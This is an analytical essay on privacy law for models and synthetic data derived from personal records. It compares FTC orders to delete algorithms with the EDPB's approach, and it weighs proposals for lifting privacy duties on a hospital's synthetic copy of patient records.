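How much that protects people depends on how Kochava does it. Under the order, a location isn't precise if it shows only an area with a radius of at least 1,850 feet. But the study in which four points were enough to single out 95% of phone users used only each user's nearest mast as the location, which is often less exact than that. A coarse trail linked to a persistent device number could still lead to a person, so Kochava would do better to remove the number too. Three former officials, two of them from the FTC, object in *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement* (Yale Journal on Regulation) that the order also lets Kochava keep using sensitive location data internally, which an earlier order against a similar company banned.

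### When the breach ends with the training

European regulators started from a different position in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), which considers what happens when a company has trained a model unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the original breach may make the later use unlawful too, depending on the case. If another company uses the model, regulators ask whether that company made an appropriate assessment first, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Two can keep a secret*. The assessment should have covered where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a violation.

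If the developer anonymises the model before anyone uses it, the breach should not affect whether that use is lawful. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* stresses that this depends on someone being able to show that no personal data is involved. Legal 500's *Processing of Personal Data in the Context of Artificial Intelligence Models* explains that the GDPR also applies to any new personal data the model handles, such as users' questions.

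Regulators can still punish the developer for the training itself. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists fines, temporary limits on processing, erasure of some or all of the dataset, and retraining among the measures they can impose. They can also order the deletion of a model, but only if that is proportionate.

The FTC's early orders and the EDPB's opinion conflict most clearly over small models. If the hospital unlawfully used its patients' records to fit a formula with two weights, it could easily show that the formula is anonymous and keep it under the EDPB's approach, but the Everalbum wording would require the hospital to delete it. The difference is smaller for large language models, because their developers may be unable to prove that the models are anonymous.

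### Deterrence and proportionality

The main argument for deleting the model is that training moves the value of the data into the weights, so a company that has finished training loses little by deleting the photos. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) quotes Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, who compared deleting the model to making a company give up money it earned by deception.

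Suppose a company gains $10 million by using photos unlawfully and has a one in five chance of getting caught. A penalty makes the breach unprofitable on average only if it exceeds $50 million. The FTC often can't impose any penalty for a first offence, and Reuters reports that the agency had no power to do so in the OkCupid case. Deletion may then be the only sanction that costs the company anything. EU regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so they can deter breaches without destroying a harmless model. This probably explains much of the difference between the two approaches.

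But deletion is an unreliable deterrent. If the model in the example is still worth $10 million when the FTC finds out, the expected loss is only $2 million. A model also loses value as better ones appear, and Clarifai deleted its models about 12 years after it got the photos.

Critics can argue that deletion penalizes a company according to the value of its model, not the seriousness of the breach. A company that misused one photo loses as much as one that misused every photo, and customers who did nothing wrong also lose out. Weil compares the Everalbum order to the "fruit of the poisonous tree", the American doctrine that keeps evidence out of court if the police found it through an illegal search. But courts admit such evidence if the police would inevitably have found it anyway, or if its connection to the search is remote enough. A similar exception would spare a model that would have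 turned out the same without the unlawful data.

Deletion can also be justified without relying on deterrence. Some people whose photos trained a facial recognition system object to having helped build it, much as the family doctors objected to what Foresight used patients' records for. Showing that the weights contain no faces doesn't answer that objection. The objection is strong when the model was built largely from their data, but weak when their data made no difference to it.

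### One record in a billion

Suppose a company trains a model on a billion records and later learns that it obtained one of them unlawfully. By then, a second company has distilled the model, a third has distilled the second company's model, and a fourth has distilled the third's.

The last model almost certainly contains nothing from the record. In the memorisation experiment described earlier, a student picked up about 0.9% of the extra examples that its teacher had memorised. If the same share passed at each of three steps, fewer than one memorised example in a million would reach the last model. The real share could be higher, because text that survives one distillation may be the kind that survives the next. But the first model probably didn't memorise a record it saw only once.

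| Rule | First model | Third-generation student |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum wording: "developed … using" the data | Delete | Unclear, since its developer never used the data |
| Cambridge Analytica wording: "originated … from" the data | Delete | Delete, if read literally |
| EDPB opinion | Lawful to use if anonymous; otherwise depends on the case | Very unlikely to be affected by the record |
| Derivative classification, if the record is a state secret | Covered if it can restate the secret | Not covered if the secret is gone, but the agency may want to decide |

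An FTC order binds only the companies it names and those acting with them, a limit the table omits. To reach the other developers, the FTC would need to bring separate cases against them, and they may not have known the record existed.

Taken literally, a rule with no minimum share would also make nearly every large model unlawful. If one record in 100 million is unlawful, a billion records would contain ten unlawful ones on average, and the chance that they contain none is about one in 22,000. The FTC could then choose to punish almost any of their developers. Its actual cases were much less extreme. In its case against Everalbum, the agency alleged that the company had used millions of facial images from customers' photos.

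Taking away only the gain from the record doesn't work either. If the first model is worth $1 billion and every record contributed equally, the unlawful one contributed $1. A proportionate response would be to delete the record, test whether the model can reproduce it, keep it out of future training, and fine the company if it was careless. The three student models could stay in use unless the test showed that the record could be reproduced.

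The answer should change if the company took most of the billion records unlawfully and knew it. Deleting the first model would then be reasonable, but 90 days is long enough for the company to distil it into a new one using lawful prompts. The Everalbum wording might not cover the new model, even though it would preserve much of what the company gained. An order could close the gap by expressly covering any model the company itself trains on the first model's answers, as some model licences already do. An outside developer that distilled the first model in good faith has a much better claim to keep the result. The EDPB asks whether such a developer checked the model's origins, which seems the right question.

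## Arguments for and against lifting the rules

Suppose the hospital has attacked its own synthetic copy of 5,000 patient records and found nobody exposed. It wants to give the copy to a university, and perhaps post it online later. The argument for freeing the copy from the privacy rules on the real records has three premises:

- What justifies a rule on a source is the harm it prevents.
- The artifact can't cause that harm by any realistic means.
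- No other reason for the rule applies to the artifact.

If all of these premises are true, keeping the rule makes research harder and protects nobody, so the rule should no longer apply to the copy. Critics have disputed each one.

### Harm to people who were never in the file

Even a copy that exposes no patient can harm people who aren't in it, as when an insurer raises premiums for a whole district. In 2014 Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argued that when a few people disclose something about themselves, companies can infer the same thing about many others who never agreed to disclose it. The synthetic copy might show, for example, that a certain combination of prescriptions often precedes dementia. An employer could then turn down applicants who take those drugs, including people who have never been to the hospital.

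Schwartz and Solove (2011), in *The PII Problem*, accept that banks and insurers can harm people with statistics about groups, but see this mainly as a matter for civil rights, discrimination and insurance law. They cite a 1977 US law against denying credit to people because they live in a poor neighbourhood. This is a good reply when it comes to the transformed copy, because restricting the copy wouldn't stop an employer from reading about the same pattern in a medical journal.

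Discrimination laws may not protect the applicants. These laws usually cover listed characteristics such as race and sex, and taking two particular drugs may not count as one. In 2019 Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", which would require organisations to justify high-risk inferences about people. That would put the duty on the employer, who causes the harm, rather than on the hospital.

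### Publication that nobody can undo

The hospital's tests cover only the attacks and outside information available today. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) kept aggregate genetic data in public databases until geneticists found a way to tell whether a particular person's DNA was in a mixture of many people's. The NIH then put the data behind access controls (Rubinstein and Hartzog, 2016, *Anonymization and Risk*), but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

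Even a small yearly risk adds up. If there is a 2% chance each year that a new attack or a leaked database will make it possible to identify patients from the published copy, the chance of this happening within 30 years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, and many of the patients would still be alive then.

Applied strictly, this objection would forbid publishing almost any statistic about people. The legal scholar Jane Yakowitz warned in 2011 that restricting public data would destroy a "data commons" that benefits many fields, and argued that the danger of re-identification was mostly theoretical. Rubinstein and Hartzog think she dismisses the danger too easily, but agree that restrictions have drawbacks. The objection is also much weaker if the hospital keeps the copy in a secure environment and lets the university work on it there, because the hospital can end that access when a new attack appears.

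### Consent, fairness and control

As in the Foresight dispute, patients may object to how someone used their records even if the result reveals nothing about them. Since 2014 the NIH has required researchers to get informed consent from new participants in genetic studies, even if the researchers will de-identify the data. Researchers must also explain the risk of re-identification and say whether they will share the data openly or under controls. Participants therefore have some say in what happens to their de-identified data. Patients may also think it unfair for a company to profit from even an anonymous copy of records they gave a public hospital for treatment.

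These reasons apply most strongly to the hospital. If it promised to use the records only for cancer research, making a copy for an advertising company would break that promise. But a student who later downloads the copy made no promise, and applying the privacy rules to her would do little to protect the patients.

Giving patients control over the copy could reduce their privacy. As Schwartz and Solove point out, an organisation can't let people see or correct their data until it has worked out which data is theirs. To offer these rights over data that nobody has linked to a name, it would first have to make the link. A patient's right to object before the hospital makes the copy doesn't have this problem.

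The case for lifting the rules is strongest when the hospital had permission to make the copy and can still withdraw it. It is weakest when the hospital broke a promise or wants to publish the copy, and passing a privacy test doesn't make up for breaking the promise.

### Masking just enough to pass

Legal relief also affects how well organisations protect data. If masking brings the hospital no relief from its duties, masking is just an extra expense. If any masking at all brings complete relief, the hospital will choose the cheapest kind. Suppose its full privacy duties cost €100,000 a year, light masking costs €10,000 and thorough masking costs €40,000. Suppose also that a graded rule would cut the cost of the duties to €80,000 after light masking and €20,000 after thorough masking. The hospital's total costs would then be:

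| Rule | No masking | Light masking | Thorough masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | €100,000 | €110,000 | €140,000 |
| Full relief for any masking | €100,000 | €10,000 | €40,000 |
| Relief that grows with protection | €100,000 | €90,000 | €60,000 |

The graded rule makes thorough masking the cheapest choice. Among the alternatives, only a pass mark that required thorough masking could do the same, but a hospital that couldn't reach that mark would have no reason to mask at all.

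In 2008, EU regulators took the position that internet providers and search engines should treat all their data as personal unless they could show "with absolute certainty" that it concerned unidentifiable users. Schwartz and Solove used the incentive argument against this position. The argument is weaker against the EDPB's current test, which requires only that the likelihood of identification be insignificant.

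In an undated column on the trade site AdExchanger, the columnist says that when regulators suggested the coded identifiers used in advertising are personal data, some colleagues responded that they might as well collect everything, perhaps even Social Security numbers. The columnist disagreed, arguing that limiting companies to coded identifiers still protects people. Companies also have a security reason to mask data, since a masked file usually does less damage if someone steals it. Masking already earns some credit under the GDPR, which lists pseudonymisation among its security measures.

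A practical weakness of graded relief is that someone has to measure the protection. If regulators reward a good score on a simple test, organisations will aim for the score. Vendors of synthetic data already rely on distance checks that miss serious leaks, and tying legal relief to those checks would make the problem worse.

### A chain of ten small changes

Suppose an editor takes a discharge letter of 100 sentences and replaces ten of the original sentences at a time with sentences from a cookbook. After ten rounds, none of the original sentences are left. Each version shares 90% of its sentences with the one before, but the first and last have none in common.

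If a 10% change never affects a document's legal status, the recipes are still a medical record. But the same reasoning works backwards. The recipes are obviously free of privacy rules, and no single step back towards the letter changes more than 10%, so the letter must be free of them too. Judging each step on its own therefore gives contradictory answers. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, because removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. The EU's guidelines on AI models raise a similar problem by leaving open whether several small modifications add up.

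Small steps can also create a new danger. Suppose the hospital publishes a yes-or-no fact about each of 1,000 patients, such as whether they smoke, and half the answers are yes. Each patient shares that answer with about 500 others. If the hospital adds nine more such facts to the same rows, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. If the facts are unrelated, about 38% of the patients will have a unique combination. An official who approved each addition because it only halved the groups would have approved a table in which hundreds of patients can be singled out by their answers.

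If a rule concerns what an artifact reveals, it makes more sense to judge the final artifact together with everything else released from the same source. The rule would then exempt the recipes but still cover the table with ten facts. The artifact's history still matters in one respect, because under differential privacy only going back to the original records weakens the guarantee further. An auditor should therefore count how often someone went back to those records, not how often someone edited the result.

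For promises and permissions, the whole chain of transformations matters, because a company could otherwise split a forbidden use into ten permitted steps. But even a rule that covers data because it was derived from the source should apply only if something of the source survives, whether information, wording or commercial value, since the rule would otherwise cover the recipes.

### Five ways to treat the same copy

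Legal scholars have proposed several alternatives to the way privacy law treats anonymous data. Their reasoning also applies to the hospital's synthetic copy, though they weren't writing about it.

In 2010 Paul Ohm argued that lawmakers should stop relying on anonymisation, because researchers would always find new kinds of data that identify people. He proposed regulating data according to who receives it, how much there is and what motive anyone has to misuse it. Verified medical researchers could receive even the real records, with penalties for misuse, but regulators would often ban public release. Yakowitz wanted to make publication easier. Under her proposal, one way to qualify is to remove direct identifiers and check that common details such as race, sex and location don't single out very small groups.

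Schwartz and Solove would keep the idea of personal data but vary the duties with the likelihood of identification. Data about a person who is identified, or probably will be, would carry all the duties. If identification is possible but unlikely, the holder would have to keep the data secure, be open about its use and maintain its quality. For some health research, the holder would also have to track and audit access. If the risk is remote, the holder could publish the data without further duties.

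Rubinstein and Hartzog would instead judge how carefully the hospital prepared the release. Their model is data security law, which can excuse a company for a breach if its precautions were reasonable. The hospital would assess the risk, release no more than necessary, choose suitable technical and contractual controls, and plan for a breach. Better masking would allow looser controls. They mention Overstock.com, which ran a million-dollar contest to improve its product recommendations. After what happened to Netflix, the company relied on synthetic data and a secure cloud service instead of releasing its customers' data to contestants.

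A lawmaker could also demand a mathematical proof. The Harvard Privacy Tools Project describes a method that translates a legal standard into a mathematical requirement, then proves that a technique meets it. The researchers applied it to differential privacy and FERPA, the US law on student records. Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues (2018) note in *Bridging the Gap between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy* that formal models cover a much broader set of risks than many privacy laws do, so a proof may protect people from attacks the lawmakers never considered.

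| Approach | Sharing the copy with a university | Posting it online |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on trusted recipients | Allowed for verified researchers | Often banned |
| Simple masking test | Allowed | Allowed if no very small group stands out |
| Duties graded by risk | Allowed, with safeguards if some risk remains | Allowed only if the risk is remote |
| Reasonable process | Allowed under a contract with an audit trail | Strongly discouraged without such a contract |
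| Formal proof | Allowed only if the generator has a proven guarantee | Allowed only if the generator has a proven guarantee |

Grading and process rules fit the evidence better than a simple masking test, but they require good judgment. Wood, Altman and colleagues (2018), in *Comments on FPF Seattle Open Data Draft Report*, argue that city data managers without statistical training can't be expected to make "flexible, risk-based" decisions. They cite Dallas, whose open data portal published the names of sexual assault victims. Many hospitals also lack statistical expertise. Salil Vadhan, one of the commenters, had earlier proposed with other colleagues that regulators keep a list of approved combinations of data, sharing method, consent and recipient. A hospital that used a listed combination wouldn't need a separate review.

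A process rule also allows a careful hospital to publish a copy that exposes someone. Rubinstein and Hartzog would reduce this risk by discouraging public release, but Yakowitz thinks that gives up too much. A proof doesn't rely on the hospital's judgment about attacks, but someone still has to choose *ε* and decide whether the mathematics matches the law. A lecture by OpenDP treats checking this match as a separate step.

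It would be sensible to require a reviewed contract before the university uses the hospital's copy, and a formal guarantee before publication. The university could then start work without waiting for a perfect dataset, and the stricter condition would apply to publication, where mistakes are permanent.

### A law of everything

Nadezhda Purtova warned in 2018 that EU data protection law was turning into "the law of everything". As companies and cities collect and analyse more data, almost any information could come to relate to someone. She thought the GDPR's demanding duties couldn't work in practice if they applied so widely. She suggested giving up the concept of personal data as the trigger for protection, rather than defining it more narrowly, and dealing with the harms that information causes.

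Others use her phrase to argue for a narrower test. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, supports the relative test that the Commission wanted to write into the GDPR. He also objects that a compromise text circulated in the Council in May would have the EDPB issue an opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation, and so help define the limits of its own powers. Such opinions are hard to challenge, because the EU's General Court dismissed a case against one as non-binding. The concern is reasonable, but the definition remains in the GDPR and the Court of Justice can still correct a regulator's reading of it. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of the Commission's narrower definition from an earlier draft.

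Both pieces came out before the EDPB published its draft guidelines in July. The newsletter post *Anonymisation After SRB* praises the draft for accepting that data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The post's main criticism is that a small company or hospital would struggle to apply the test. The draft's long list of possible attackers may push people towards assuming the worst case, and according to the post, the draft gives too little weight to arrangements that combine contracts with access limits, logging and audits.

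The post also points out that, under the rule on processors, a company that analyses the hospital's data without being able to see whose it is may get no legal relief for its privacy technology. It proposes keeping such companies under the GDPR but giving them lighter duties if their safeguards are real.

### Who has to prove what, and for how long

The hospital should have to make the initial case for releasing the copy, because it can test the copy using the real records and the generator, while its patients have neither. But no set of tests can rule out every future attack, so requiring certainty would prevent every release.

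*Anonymisation After SRB* suggests a rebuttable presumption. Regulators would presume the copy anonymous for particular recipients and purposes if the hospital used recognised methods, documented the attacks it tried, controlled access, kept the source data separate or deleted it, and had an independent audit. Someone who disagreed would need evidence, such as an attack that works on one patient. This is fair only if outsiders can look for such evidence. Auditors would need access to the copy, and any ban on re-identification would need an exception for security research, as Rubinstein and Hartzog note.

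How strong the hospital's evidence should be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the copy exposes someone, *H* the net loss if it does, and *B* the net benefit of releasing it if it doesn't. Release does more good than harm on average if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If a wrong publication would do 50 times as much harm as a safe one would do good, *p*, the probability that publication is a mistake, must be below 1/51, or about 2%. If the university uses the copy in a secure environment, a mistake might do only five times as much harm as safe use would do good, and the limit would be 1/6, or about 17%. The same test results could therefore justify sharing the copy but not publishing it. The calculation shows why an irreversible release needs stronger evidence, but a hospital can only guess at the numbers. It also doesn't replace the EDPB's test, which protects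 each patient however large the benefit to others.

The EDPB recommends periodic checks, but *Anonymisation After SRB* lists questions that the EDPB's draft leaves open. How often should the hospital check? Who is responsible once the university has passed the copy on? What happens if the hospital has deleted the originals, or if another organisation leaks data that makes identification possible?

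A fixed expiry date would answer some of the objections to lifting the rules. The hospital could approve the university's use for two years, for example, and renew it only after new tests. It would have to check sooner if an attack on the same kind of generator succeeded or matching records leaked. Schwartz and Solove suggest using metadata to attach duties to the data. The metadata could also include a contact and the approval's end date for each later holder. Each holder would then be responsible for its own use, and the hospital would be responsible for warning the others.

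If the hospital deletes the originals, it can't repeat the most informative tests, but keeping them for decades would leave another file that someone could steal. It could keep them for the two years of the first approval and then delete them, saving the test results. Later checks would have to rely on attacks that need only the copy and outside information, and the hospital should withdraw the copy if those checks can no longer support the approval. Once it publishes the copy, it can only stop offering downloads and warn its patients, so it has to allow for future attacks before it publishes.
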